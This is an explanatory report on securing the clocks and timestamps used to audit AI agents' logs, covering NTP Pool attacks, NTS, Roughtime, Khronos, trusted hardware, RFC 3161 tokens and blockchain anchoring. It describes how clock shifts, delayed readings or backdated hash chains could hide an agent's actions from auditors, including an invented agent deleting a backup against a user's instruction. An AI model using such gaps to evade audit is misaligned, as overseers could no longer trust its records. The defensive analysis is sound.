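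The 19.7% figure measures shared failure more than shared control. If two strangers rent machines from the same hosting company, a network failure there may take both machines offline, but neither person can make the other's server give a false time. The 56% figure is more relevant to attacks by volunteers, though it may be too high, because Beverly and Rye could identify the account behind only 46% of the servers they found.

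Their estimate of how easily an attacker could capture a country's traffic uses a setting called *netspeed*. Each volunteer chooses a netspeed, and the pool treats it as a weight: a server with twice the netspeed appears in about twice as many answers. If a country's existing servers have a total netspeed of n, and an attacker adds S servers with the maximum netspeed m, the attacker's share is

S × m / (n + S × m)

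To reach a share f, the attacker needs

S = n × f / (m × (1 − f)), rounded up.

Getting half the traffic takes n / m servers. The maximum netspeed is 3 Gbps, so ten servers are enough wherever the existing total is 30 Gbps or less. Beverly and Rye calculated that one server would be enough in more than half of all countries, and ten or fewer in 90%.

In August 2025, Beverly and Rye tested the calculation on the pool's servers in Hungary that use IPv6, the newer type of internet address. The six existing servers had a total netspeed of 4.101 Gbps, so the formula gives two new servers. At 3 Gbps each, these should have received 59% of the traffic, but they appeared in 46.8% of the answers. Beverly and Rye attribute the difference to the servers also serving clients in other countries. The estimate seems roughly right but slightly overstates the attacker's share.

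In 2021, Perry and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 50 to 250 servers to capture half the traffic. Their estimate was for the US, Canada, the UK, Germany and France, which have many servers, so the newer figure doesn't mean that attacks there have become easier. The advance is the newer method, which covers every country and doesn't require anyone to add servers first.

The study does not show that anyone has used the pool to shift clocks, and the two servers in Hungary gave the correct time throughout. Capturing half of the answers also does not give an attacker control of half of the clients. An answer lists up to four servers, and if a client compares four, at least three must be false to form a majority. Two servers were too few for this, although an attacker can easily register more addresses. A client that follows a single server does not have this protection.

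A dishonest server may still be a danger after it is removed from the pool. Beverly and Rye ran a server that received about 350 million requests a day over IPv4. In the month after it left the pool, it still received about 25 million a day. An attacker could give correct times while the pool was monitoring the server and false times later. Beverly and Rye suggest that the pool consider a server's owner, age and network when choosing servers for clients. They have shared their findings with the pool's operators.

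Few agents in large clouds are likely to depend on the pool. For example, a harness on AWS that uses Amazon's time source does not. The risk is greater for agents on privately run Linux machines with default settings.

### The wrong year in November 2012

A time source can also be badly wrong without being attacked. On 19 November 2012, computers in many places switched to the year 2000. Bambenek (2012), in *Behind the Random NTP Bizarreness of Incorrect Year Being Set*, traced this to a server at the US Naval Observatory, one of the country's main sources of official time. The server had come back from a reboot with the wrong year, and other time servers passed on the error.

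An operator reported on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, that two of the observatory's public servers were wrong by about 12 years. In a later discussion, Owen (2016) quotes a list member who remembered the fault starting at 21:07 UTC and lasting an hour. According to Malhotra and colleagues, the fault caused outages in login servers, telephone exchanges and routers.

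Authentication would not have helped, since the messages came from the observatory. Comparing servers did help, according to the operator on the NANOG list, who reported that a machine with enough other sources had ignored both faulty ones. Three sources might not have been enough, because if two were the observatory's servers, the majority would have agreed on the year 2000. The number of servers matters less than whether they can all go wrong for the same reason.

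Smaller errors are common. When Malhotra and colleagues scanned the internet in April 2015, about 10.1 million addresses responded as time servers, and 1.7 million of them were wrong by at least ten seconds. Most of these errors probably didn't spread to other computers, because NTP is good at rejecting servers with the wrong time.

### What a shifted clock does to an AI audit

The studies of clock attacks discussed here are experiments, measurements and surveys, and none describes a real attack on an AI system's clock. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, METR found tampering with the content of transcripts, not with a clock. The likely effects of a clock attack on an audit are inferred from how logs and credentials use the time.

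An auditor usually starts by choosing a period to search. If an agent sends an email at 14:03 while the harness's clock is 90 minutes slow, the log dates the email to 12:33, and a search from 14:00 to 15:00 will miss it. A check for deleted or edited lines will find nothing wrong, because nobody has altered the log.

A shifted clock can also make effects seem to precede their causes. If the supplier's mail server has the correct time and the harness's clock is ten minutes fast, the supplier's reply may seem to arrive before the agent sent its email. This order is impossible, so it reveals that a clock is wrong. A false but plausible order is more dangerous. If an agent deleted a backup five minutes after a user told it to keep the backup, but the clock that recorded the instruction was ten minutes fast, the deletion will seem to have come first.

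An attacker who wants to hide the order of two events may only need to increase the clock's uncertainty until the events' uncertainty intervals overlap.

Computers also use the time to decide whether a credential is valid. Malhotra and colleagues list how far a clock must move before various protections fail. The shift is usually years for the certificates that identify websites, but only minutes for Kerberos, a common login system, and for services that check the time of each request. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, accepted only requests dated within 15 minutes of its own time, to prevent anyone from copying an old request and reusing it. Shifting the server's clock by 16 minutes would make some expired requests acceptable.

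A wrong clock may cause a server to accept an expired permission and also hide the error in the log. Suppose an agent's permission to use a database expires at 14:00, but the database server's clock is an hour slow. At 14:30, the server lets the agent in and records the access at 13:30. An auditor who compares that record with the permission will wrongly conclude that the agent was authorised.

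## Protocols and hardware that protect the time

Four main methods protect a clock. Network Time Security authenticates the messages between a client and its server, Roughtime has servers sign their answers, Khronos compares the times reported by many servers, and trusted hardware keeps a clock that ordinary software cannot change.

### Network Time Security

*Network Time Security* (NTS) adds authentication to NTP. Franke, Sibold and colleagues, in *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, set out how it works:

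1. The client opens a connection to a key server using TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. The key server presents a certificate, in which an authority that the client already trusts confirms the server's identity.
2. Both sides derive two secret keys from this connection, one for each direction. The key server sends the address of a time server and a supply of *cookies*, then closes the connection.
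3. The client sends the time server an ordinary NTP request, adding a random identifier, a cookie and an authentication tag made with the first key.
4. The time server recovers the keys from the cookie and checks the tag. It replies with the time, the same identifier, a tag made with the second key, and a new cookie.
5. The client discards the reply if the tag is wrong or the identifier doesn't match a request it is waiting on.

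In the format Franke and colleagues suggest, a cookie contains the client's two keys, encrypted with a secret that only the servers have. A time server can therefore handle very many clients without storing anything about them. The client normally uses each cookie once, so that nobody watching the network can use it to recognise a laptop that has moved to a new address. The time itself travels unencrypted because it isn't secret.

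A valid NTS reply shows the client which server answered, that the server was answering this request, and that nobody altered the message on the way. It can't show this to anyone else, because the client holds the same keys as the server and could have made the reply itself. An operator therefore can't use a saved reply to convince an auditor that its clock was right.

Like any authentication, NTS doesn't protect against a dishonest server or delayed messages, and a delay can still cause an error of up to half the round trip. Under NTP's standard settings, a client rejects a server if the round trip to the reference clock exceeds one second, which limits the error to half a second, though some clients accept longer delays. An error of half a second is small enough for recording when an email was sent, but it is more than six times the 80 ms gap between the deletion and the instruction in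 the earlier example.

An attacker on the network path can also block the key exchange. Some clients might then switch to ordinary NTP, which the attacker can forge. Franke and colleagues advise that clients never make this switch unless the user explicitly tells them to.

Nasrullah and Anwar report that researchers who applied formal verification to NTS found two vulnerabilities in the version they analysed. The analysis was partial because the tool could not model time or clocks.

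### The start-up problem and adoption

A certificate is valid only between two dates, so a client needs the approximate date to check it. Suppose a certificate is valid from 1 March to 30 May 2026, and a machine whose clock has no battery starts up on 12 May with its date set to 1 January 1970. It will reject the genuine certificate as not yet valid. If it ignores the dates instead, it may accept an expired certificate from an attacker who has stolen the matching private key.

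Franke and colleagues say this problem has no perfect solution, but they suggest several precautions. The client can regularly save the time to disk and reject any certificate that expired before the last saved time. It can check that the first time reading it receives falls within the certificate's validity period. It can also use several servers, so that one stolen key is not enough to mislead it. The first precaution is weaker on a virtual machine restored from an old snapshot, because the restore may also bring back an older saved time.

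Few governments offer NTS to the public. In March 2026, APNIC described a national NTS service in Sweden and said that Brazil and Germany appeared to be the only other countries with a public one. Companies and volunteers run the other NTS servers. The number of public services doesn't show how many computers use NTS.

### Roughtime

Roughtime is a protocol for clients that may not know the date and want evidence if a server gives the wrong time. Ladd and Dansarie (2026) describe it in *Roughtime*, a draft dated 17 March 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, had approved the draft as an experimental protocol, but in spring 2026 it was still awaiting final editing before publication in the IETF's RFC series.

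A client starts with a list of servers and their long-term public keys. It sends a server a 32-byte random value, and the server returns a signed message containing the time, an error radius in seconds, and a hash that depends on the client's request. The server guarantees that the true time was within the radius of the stated time when it processed the request. The radius is at least one second, or three if the server has no information about leap seconds.

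The signature depends on the random value, so the server must have signed after the client chose that value, and an attacker can't reuse an old reply. Unlike an NTS tag, the signature can serve as proof to a third party, because anyone with the public key can check it and the client could not have made it.

The server signs with a temporary key, which its long-term key certifies for a limited period. The client checks that the time in the reply falls within that period, so it doesn't need to have the correct date already. But someone who steals an old temporary key can still sign false times within that key's validity period, which is one reason clients should query several servers.

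### A contradiction between three servers

A Roughtime client asks at least three servers for the time, one after another. In each request after the first, the nonce is a hash of the whole previous reply and a new random number. Each of these requests must therefore have been created after the reply it hashes, so anyone who later sees the messages can verify their order without trusting the client's clock.

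Here is an invented example in which server C is ten minutes slow and every server gives a radius of three seconds:

| Order | Server | Signed time | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12:00:00 | 11:59:57 | 12:00:03 |
| 2 | B | 12:00:01 | 11:59:58 | 12:00:04 |
| 3 | C | 11:50:02 | 11:49:59 | 11:50:05 |

The client checks, for every pair of replies, that the earliest time in the first is not after the latest time in the second. A and B pass, since 11:59:57 is before 12:00:04. A and C fail, since 11:59:57 is after 11:50:05, and B and C fail in the same way.

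A and C can't both be right, because A would then have answered after 11:59:57 and C, which answered after A, would have answered before 11:50:05. A slow network or client can't cause this contradiction, because any delay between the requests only makes the correct time for C to report later.

The client can put the messages into a "malfeasance report", which proves that the replies came in this order and that at least one server signed a wrong time. It doesn't prove which server was wrong or whether the cause was a broken clock, a lie or a stolen key. A and B could both be ten minutes fast, although their agreement makes C the obvious suspect.

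If C were ten minutes fast, it would answer 12:10:02. The first round would not reveal the error, because the client might have waited ten minutes before asking C. The client therefore goes through the servers twice in the same order. When A answers 12:00:03 in the second round, the latest time its answer allows is 12:00:06, which contradicts C's earlier answer that the time was at least 12:09:59.

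The check misses small errors. With radii of three seconds, a server can be wrong by about six seconds without contradicting an accurate one.

Ladd and Dansarie leave open who maintains the list of trusted servers and who judges the reports, though they call these matters essential for security. They suggest an online forum where people review the evidence as one simple option. They also let each client set how long it will wait for a reply, and an attacker can delay a reply by up to that limit.

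Servers should deliberately send some replies with wrong times and invalid signatures to expose clients that don't check signatures, because those clients will accept the replies.

Roughtime is too coarse to order an agent's actions within a few seconds, but it can limit the damage from an attack on NTP. If a client's clock is accurate to within 3 seconds and may drift by 50 ppm, the uncertainty grows to 3 + 4.32 = 7.32 seconds after a day. If the client rejects any NTP measurement outside that range, an attacker can't move its clock by 16 minutes at a time. Roughtime can also supply the date that a client needs to check an NTS certificate.

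### Khronos

NTS and Roughtime authenticate individual servers, whereas Khronos relies on numbers. Deutsch, Rozen Schiff and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing (Network) Time Travel with Chronos*, presented the original design. Rozen Schiff, Dolev and colleagues (2024), in *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol*, describe the current version under the name Khronos. It runs alongside an ordinary NTP client and takes over the clock only if its own estimate differs by more than a threshold, 30 ms by default. With the recommended settings, it works as follows:

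1. Every two weeks, the client collects the addresses of about 500 servers, mainly by looking up the NTP Pool in DNS.
2. At each check, it picks 15 of these servers at random and measures its offset from each.
3. It discards the five lowest and the five highest offsets.
4. If the other five are within 50 ms of each other and roughly match the client's record of its recent clock corrections, it uses their average.
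5. Otherwise it picks another 15 servers. After three failures it queries the whole list, discards the lowest and highest thirds, and averages the rest.

An attacker needs at least ten of the 15 servers to control the result. If the attacker has only nine, the other six are honest. If an honest answer is among the middle five, the other four must be within 50 ms of it. If none is, the six honest answers must be split between the five lowest and the five highest, so the middle answers lie between two honest ones and their average is close to the true time.

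Rozen Schiff and colleagues say that an attacker who controls a seventh of the 500 servers would need over 20 years on average to shift a clock by 100 ms. This figure could come from a simple calculation. If each of the 15 servers has a one in seven chance of being the attacker's, the chance that the attacker controls at least ten is about 1 in 190,000. With one check an hour, this would happen about once every 21 years.

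### The objection about name lookup

Chronos's security result depends on the attacker controlling only a small share of the client's list of time servers. The client builds that list through DNS, and attackers can falsify DNS responses. Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner (2020) argued in *Pitfalls of Provably Secure Systems in Internet* that this made Chronos easier to attack than ordinary NTP.

At the time, Chronos built its list from 24 hourly lookups, each normally returning four addresses. A single false answer could contain up to 89 addresses and prevent later lookups from adding more. If the attacker succeeded at the twelfth lookup, the list would contain 11 × 4 = 44 genuine addresses and 89 false ones, giving the attacker 67% of it. The attacker had twelve chances to falsify a lookup, compared with one against an ordinary client.

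If the attacker controlled two thirds of the list, they would control at least ten of the 15 servers in about 60% of checks, up from 1 in 190,000. The mathematics of Chronos would still be correct, but its central assumption would be false.

Jeitner and colleagues suggested accepting at most four addresses from each DNS answer and rejecting answers marked to be stored for a long time. They added that neither measure would stop an attacker who controlled the victim's DNS for a whole day.

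The 2024 description of Khronos comes closest to replying to the 2020 attack. It covers attackers who use false DNS answers to redirect traffic for some of the servers, but excludes those who can affect a much larger share. Rozen Schiff and colleagues reason that the world has thousands of time servers, so anyone able to affect most of them could probably do far worse things than shift clocks. This is a weak reply, because the 2020 attack only requires control of most of the servers on one client's list.

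The newer version may nevertheless be harder to attack in this way. Adding 89 false addresses to 500 honest ones would make 15% of the list false, close to the seventh in the security claim. But this assumes that the list keeps growing after the false answer, and the description of the lookup includes neither of the suggested fixes. According to Huston (2023), *Last Call Review of draft-ietf-ntp-chronos-14*, the draft still did not mention DNS in June 2023.

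An attacker can also join the NTP Pool openly. Perry and colleagues, two of whom had helped to design Chronos, wrote in 2021 that the assumption that few servers are malicious "can easily be violated in practice". Khronos offers some protection because it combines the addresses from its lookups into one set, so two servers that appear in half of all the answers should be only two entries among 500. An attacker would need about 71 addresses to make up a seventh of the set.

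### Other doubts about Khronos

The security argument for Khronos does not cover a router that every message passes through. In the IETF's 2023 review comments, Robert Wilton asked whether someone who controlled a coffee shop's Wi-Fi router could defeat Khronos by delaying all the time messages, and Éric Vyncke made a similar point about internet providers. Roman Danyliw, another reviewer, was unsure how much Khronos had been tested in real use.

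In June 2023, Ask Bjørn Hansen, who runs the NTP Pool, objected on an IETF mailing list that collecting data from 1,000 of the pool's servers would be "a severe abuse" and could destroy the service if many clients did it. Neta Rozen Schiff replied that 1,000 was an upper limit and that clients would ask only tens of servers for the time. The final version of the proposal recommends 500 servers and has clients check the time about a tenth as often as NTP does.

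Khronos is not meant for data centres that have their own atomic clocks, GPS receivers or dedicated time servers, so for AI oversight it is mainly relevant to agents on machines that use public time servers.

### Clocks in trusted hardware

None of these protocols stops an operator, or an agent with administrator rights, from resetting the clock afterwards. Trusted hardware is meant to keep a clock that ordinary software can't change. Nasrullah and Anwar compare three kinds:

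- *TrustZone*, in Arm processors, has a protected area with its own secure counter and timer.
- *SGX*, in Intel processors, protects the code and data of a single program in an *enclave*. Early versions had to go through the operating system to read the time. Newer ones can read the processor's counter directly, but privileged software can still shift that counter.
- A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a security chip with a counter that only moves forward. It is outside the processor, so reading it is slow.

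TrustZone gives its protected software the most direct access to a secure clock, but that software can have flaws. Nasrullah and Anwar count 50 flaws, seven of them critical, found between 2018 and 2023 in OP-TEE, a program that runs in the protected area. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can take over the secure clock and hide fairly easily.

The main difficulty with SGX is delay. Suppose a harness runs in an enclave and asks a secure clock for the time at 14:00. The clock answers correctly, but the operating system holds the answer for 20 minutes. The harness then sends an email at 14:20 and records the time as 14:00. Encryption and signatures don't prevent this, because the answer is genuine. Reading a counter directly doesn't fully solve the problem, since the operating system decides when the enclave runs and can pause it between reading the time and using it.

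A delayed reading is always earlier than the true time, so it still shows that the email went out no earlier than 14:00. To find the latest time it could have gone out, the harness must also measure how long it waited, using a counter that the host can't slow or shift.

Researchers have built partial solutions for SGX. *Timeseal* protects the enclave's time readings against delay, and *T3E* uses the TPM's counters. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, any program that needs the trusted time must run inside the protected area, and more code there means more possible flaws. These clocks also lack secure synchronisation, so they can measure elapsed time but can't establish the date by themselves. Other systems protect an enclave's network messages from alteration, but the operating system can still delay the messages.

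Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) propose a different design, in which every program on the machine, trusted or not, could read a counter that runs at a fixed rate and that no software can change. A separate processor would get the time from the network and publish corrections in registers that ordinary software can read but not write. Programs could then get the time without entering the protected area, and the operating system would not handle the time messages. Precise clocks can help attackers infer secrets from how long computations take, so the machine's firmware would limit access to the counter and the precision of its readings.

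This proposal has not been tested, and it would not remove network delays or address physical attacks. Physical attacks matter most when the operator is the one being examined, because the operator usually has access to the hardware or can choose who does.

The table compares how well the four protections work against each party who might cause a wrong time. None of the protections stops someone from editing a timestamp after the harness has written it.

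| Protection | Faulty clock | Outside attacker | Operator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTS | Corrects the client's drift, but accepts a faulty server's time | Stops forgery on the network; delay can still cause an error of up to half the round trip | None: the operator can reset the clock or run the server | None if the agent has administrator rights |
| Roughtime | Reveals server errors larger than the radii allow | Stops forgery; can expose a dishonest server; limits delay | Little: the operator can't forge an independent server's reply, but can ignore it | Little, for the same reason, if the agent has administrator rights |
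| Khronos | Discards outlying servers | Resists control of a small share of servers; fails if the attacker controls the lookup or a shared path | None: the operator can switch it off | None if the agent has administrator rights |
| Trusted hardware | Doesn't correct drift without an outside source | Resists attackers with administrator rights, except through delay or flaws in protected software | Partial: resists changes by ordinary software, but not physical attacks | Partial: administrator rights don't let the agent set a secure clock, but may let it delay readings |

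## Proof that a record existed by a certain date

A common defence against later changes to a log's timestamps is a *hash chain*, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 36, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 37.

A hash chain does not stop a log's owner from backdating it. Suppose an operator writes a log of safety checks on 12 May and wants it to appear to date from 3 March. The operator puts false dates in every entry, computes the hash of the first entry, copies it into the second, and repeats this through the last entry. An ordinary computer can do this for thousands of entries in about a second. An auditor will then find that every hash matches and every date is in order.

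The owner can also insert a false entry into an old log and recompute the hashes after it. An auditor can detect this only if someone other than the owner kept a hash from the original log. If an auditor received the hash of entry 40 on 12 May, the owner can't change any of the first 40 entries afterwards without causing a mismatch. So to prove that a record existed by a certain date, the owner has to give the hash to someone else, who dates it.

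### A signed token from an authority

The usual method is a protocol known as RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*:

1. The client computes the hash of its record.
2. It sends a time-stamping authority the hash, the name of the hash function and, usually, a large random number. The record itself stays with the client.
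3. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It then signs a *token* containing the hash, the time in UTC, a serial number that it never reuses, and the client's random number. The token may also state how accurate the time is.
4. The client checks the signature, the hash and the random number. An old reply would contain a different number.
5. Later, an auditor computes the hash of the record again, compares it with the one in the token, and checks the authority's signature and certificate.

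If the token gives a time of 10:00:00 on 3 June and an accuracy of one second, the authority made the token between 09:59:59 and 10:00:01, so the record existed by 10:00:01. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets out a baseline policy for authorities accurate to one second or better. If the token omits the accuracy, the auditor may have to look for it in the authority's policy.

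The authority sees only the hash, so it can't vouch for what the record contains. The token doesn't identify the client either. An operator could get tokens for three versions of a log and later produce only the most convenient one, and that version's token would not show that the other two exist.

### When the authority's key expires or is stolen

An auditor who accepts a token trusts the authority to have an accurate clock and to sign only true times. The auditor also assumes that nobody else has the authority's signing key and that the hash function is still secure.

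When an authority retires a key, it revokes the matching certificate. According to Adams and colleagues, tokens from before the revocation remain valid if the authority gives an ordinary reason, such as having replaced the key. If it gives no reason, auditors must treat every token signed with that key as invalid, including genuine ones.

A stolen key does more damage because the thief can sign tokens with any date, including dates before the theft. No token signed with that key is reliable by itself. The authority may be able to pick out the genuine ones if it kept a list of all the tokens it issued. A record's owner can prepare for a theft by getting tokens from two authorities, since a thief would need both keys to forge the pair.

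Keys expire and hash functions weaken over time, so a record that must last for many years needs a new token before the old one becomes unreliable. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that the new token must cover both the record and the old token. Haber and Stornetta had earlier suggested renewing the old token alone, which fails if someone breaks the hash function. A forger could then find a second document with the same hash, and the old token would match both.

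### Linking timestamps together

RFC 3161 does not prevent a dishonest authority from signing a false time. Haber and Stornetta had proposed a solution ten years earlier in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). In their scheme, each timestamp certificate contains a sequence number, the time, the client's identity and hash, and information from the previous certificate. The service also tells each client who made the next request. An auditor checking a disputed timestamp can ask the next client for its certificate, which must contain the disputed hash, and can then follow the chain in either direction.

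Suppose the service issues certificate 500 at 10:00 and certificate 501 at 10:05. The next day, a client bribes the service to date a new record to 10:02. The false certificate would have to fit between the two, but another client already holds certificate 501, which contains information from 500 and nothing about the new record. The service can't issue a certificate with a future date either, because the certificate would have to include hashes that other clients haven't sent yet. The remaining attack is to forge a chain of certificates long enough that the auditor gives up before reaching a genuine one.

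The scheme depends on at least some clients keeping their certificates. It also places each request only between the ones before and after it, so it works best for a busy service.

Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme that needs no central service. The record's own hash determines which clients must sign it as witnesses, so the record's owner can't choose ones who would help with a forgery. If a fraction *ε* of clients is dishonest and the scheme requires *k* witnesses, a forger must try about (1/*ε*)^*k* hashes before finding one that selects only dishonest witnesses. With one dishonest client in ten and 20 witnesses, that is about 10^20 attempts.

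### Hash trees and newspapers

Another way to limit how much an authority must be trusted is to publish the hashes so widely that nobody can change them. Publishing a separate hash for every record would be impractical, so Bayer and colleagues combine many hashes into one with a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree. For four records, A to D, the service hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results together to produce the *root*.

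The service needs to publish only the root. To prove that A was in the tree, A's owner keeps B's hash and the combined hash of C and D, which are enough to recompute the root from A. A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so it takes 10 hashes for 1,024 records and 20 for about a million.

Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety has used linked timestamps commercially since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows one of Surety's hashes in a 2018 copy of the New York Times.

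### Anchoring in a public blockchain

A root can also go into a public blockchain, which is called *anchoring*. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a block of transactions. Each block contains the hash of the block before it, so to alter an old block, an attacker would have to solve the puzzles for that block and all later ones again, faster than the other miners extend the chain. The developer Peter Todd created OpenTimestamps, a free service that combines any number of timestamps into one Bitcoin transaction.

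Bitcoin's dates are much less precise than an authority's, and much less reliable than the order of its blocks. The miner writes the time in the block, and other computers accept that time if it is later than the median of the previous 11 blocks' times and less than two hours ahead of the network's time. The times are accurate only to within hours, according to *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (Szalachowski, 2018). *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018) reports that 13,618 (2.7%) of the first 500,000 blocks have an earlier time than the block before them, about 1,000 of them by more than ten minutes.

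| Method | What the auditor relies on | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Token from an authority | The authority's honesty, clock and key | One second or better under the baseline policy |
| Linked timestamps | Other clients who kept their certificates | The time between neighbouring requests |
| Root in a newspaper | Surviving copies | One issue, usually a day |
| Root in Bitcoin | Miners who don't collude to rewrite the chain | Hours |

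Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) recommends using a reputable timestamping authority unless a project must avoid trusting anyone, and adds that a project can use both an authority and Bitcoin. Preferring an authority seems right for most agent logs, because a Bitcoin timestamp can be off by hours, and an error that large would make the date useless for many questions about what an agent did.

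### No later than, and no earlier than

None of these methods shows that a record is recent. A company could write all of a week's daily inspection reports on Monday and then get a genuine token for each one on the day it was supposedly written.

An author can show that a record was made no earlier than a certain time by including a fresh token from an authority, as in Barker's method for signatures. Any other public value that nobody could have predicted also works, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block. Starling Lab compares this to kidnappers photographing a hostage with that day's newspaper.

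The invented email from step 36 of run 0417 can be bounded on both sides in this way:

1. The harness sends the authority the hash of entry 35 and receives a token with the time 14:00:00 and an accuracy of one second.
2. The harness writes entry 36, with its own timestamp of 14:03:07, and includes the hash of that token.
3. It sends the hash of entry 36 to the authority and receives a second token with the time 14:05:00 and the same accuracy.

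| Bound on entry 36 | Time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier than | 13:59:59 | The entry contains the hash of the first token |
| No later than | 14:05:01 | The second token contains the hash of the entry |

The harness therefore wrote the entry within a window of 5 minutes and 2 seconds, whatever its own clock showed. If the clock had been 90 minutes slow, the entry's timestamp would have been 12:33:07, and the auditor would have known it was wrong. An error of one minute would have gone unnoticed, because the timestamp would still have been within the bounds.

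The hash chain extends these bounds to other entries. If entry 40 has a token with the time 14:20:00, the harness must have written entries 37 to 39 between 13:59:59 and 14:20:01, because they depend on entry 36 and entry 40 depends on them. A harness can therefore bound the times of many log entries with a few tokens.

But the bounds apply to the entry, not to the email. The harness could have sent the email at 13:50 and recorded it at 14:03. Haber and Stornetta note that both bounds apply to an event only if the timestamping is part of the event. Their example is a telephone switch that can't process a call without information from the previous call. The bounds also don't establish whether the entry is true.

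Szalachowski uses the same construction to date Bitcoin blocks. He gets a token for one block, puts the token's hash in the next block, and gets a token for that block. This narrows the uncertainty from hours to about ten minutes. It can also expose a dishonest or faulty authority, because the second token must have a later time than the first.

### How WoSign's false dates came to light

Web certificates have been backdated. The *certificate authority* that signs a website's certificate also sets the date from which it is valid. Industry rules barred authorities from issuing certificates based on SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016. WoSign, a Chinese authority, kept issuing them and dated them December 2015. It signed them with its real key, so checking the signatures could not reveal the false dates.

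A 2016 investigation by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found an unusual cluster of SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday. Tyro, an Australian payments company, began using a certificate with that date about six months later. The certificate came from StartCom, another authority, which WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. None of this was conclusive by itself, since a company may get a certificate long before using it, but the pattern was hard to explain innocently.

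In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject certificates that the two authorities dated after 21 October 2016. Because the authorities set those dates themselves, Mozilla warned that it would stop trusting them completely if they backdated any more certificates.

Public certificate logs make such backdating easier to detect. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes their design. Each log is a hash tree that anyone can read and to which the operator may only add entries. When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed, timestamped promise to add it within a fixed maximum delay, commonly 24 hours.

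A certificate dated December that first appears in a log in June is suspicious, but it may have been submitted late rather than backdated. The evidence is stronger if the certificate contains the log's promise, because the authority must have received the promise before signing the certificate. If a certificate dated 20 December contains a promise dated 18 January, and the log's clock was right, the authority signed the certificate at least four weeks after its stated date.

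A certificate may already be in use but not appear in the log until the next day, so an auditor who finds no entry must wait for the permitted delay to pass before accusing the log's operator of breaking its promise.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain, hash trees and a blockchain to protect records of what agents do. Its prototype records each action as an event with eight fields, including the action the model proposed, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects, but does not record the model's reasoning.

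The recorder links the events in a hash chain and divides them into epochs of, for example, 100 events. It builds a hash tree for each epoch, hashes the tree's root together with the previous epoch's result, and puts the new 32-byte result on a public blockchain. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's result no longer matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation that each anchor needed on a test network. They then estimated prices for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a cheaper "layer 2" network that runs on top of it:

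| Events per anchor | Time between anchors at one event a second | Layer 2 cost per 100,000 events | Ethereum cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

These prices are rough because they depend on assumed fees and exchange rates. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing an epoch. Most tool calls take long enough that these delays would hardly matter.

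The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and *fork* (a second, conflicting version of the log). The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only changes to the last event, which has no later entry to expose them. However, the test apparently left the later hashes unchanged. If the log's owner had recomputed them, the hash chain alone would not have detected the tampering. It also failed to detect the forks, which the researchers found only by comparing them with the anchored values.

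An anchor shows that an epoch's events existed by the time of the block. The design doesn't add a fresh public value to the events, so it doesn't show that they are recent. The operator can also change events before anchoring them, and can delay the anchoring.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim for completeness. It protects the events that reach the recorder, but if an agent acts through some other route, the log will not record the action and will still pass every check. They did not test the system against a time-stamping authority, and they accept that an authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one beforehand. An AI company and its regular auditor could easily make such an agreement, so the blockchain is more useful in disputes between organisations that have not made one.

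*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a prototype that seals the record of a whole run with a signature, an RFC 3161 token and a hash-tree log. If a run lasts two days, one token at the end shows that the record existed by then, but not when any particular step took place. Whoever holds the signing key can also seal a false record, and no later check will detect it.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hash-tree log that runs on the user's own computer. A proof that one action is among 10,000 entries takes only 448 bytes. The design resists tampering by the agent, but anyone with full administrator rights can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves anchoring the tree's roots outside the computer to future work.

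### Proposed formats for agent records

Several people have proposed standard formats for such records to the IETF in individual *Internet-Drafts*, which lack the Proposed Standard status of RFC 3161. A draft is valid for at most six months unless its author updates it, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite one except as work in progress.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained format and forbids backdated timestamps. But the automatic check only confirms that the timestamps never decrease, so a chain in which every date is ten weeks too early would pass. An RFC 3161 token would reveal this, but the August version of the draft makes tokens optional and recommends them only for agents with stronger identity checks.

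The draft also requires the harness, or another recorder, to log certain decisions before the action takes place. For example, it must record a refused action before the action could have run. The recorder labels each record as written before or after the action. It could falsify this label, and detecting that requires both an outside timestamp on the record and independent evidence of when the action happened.

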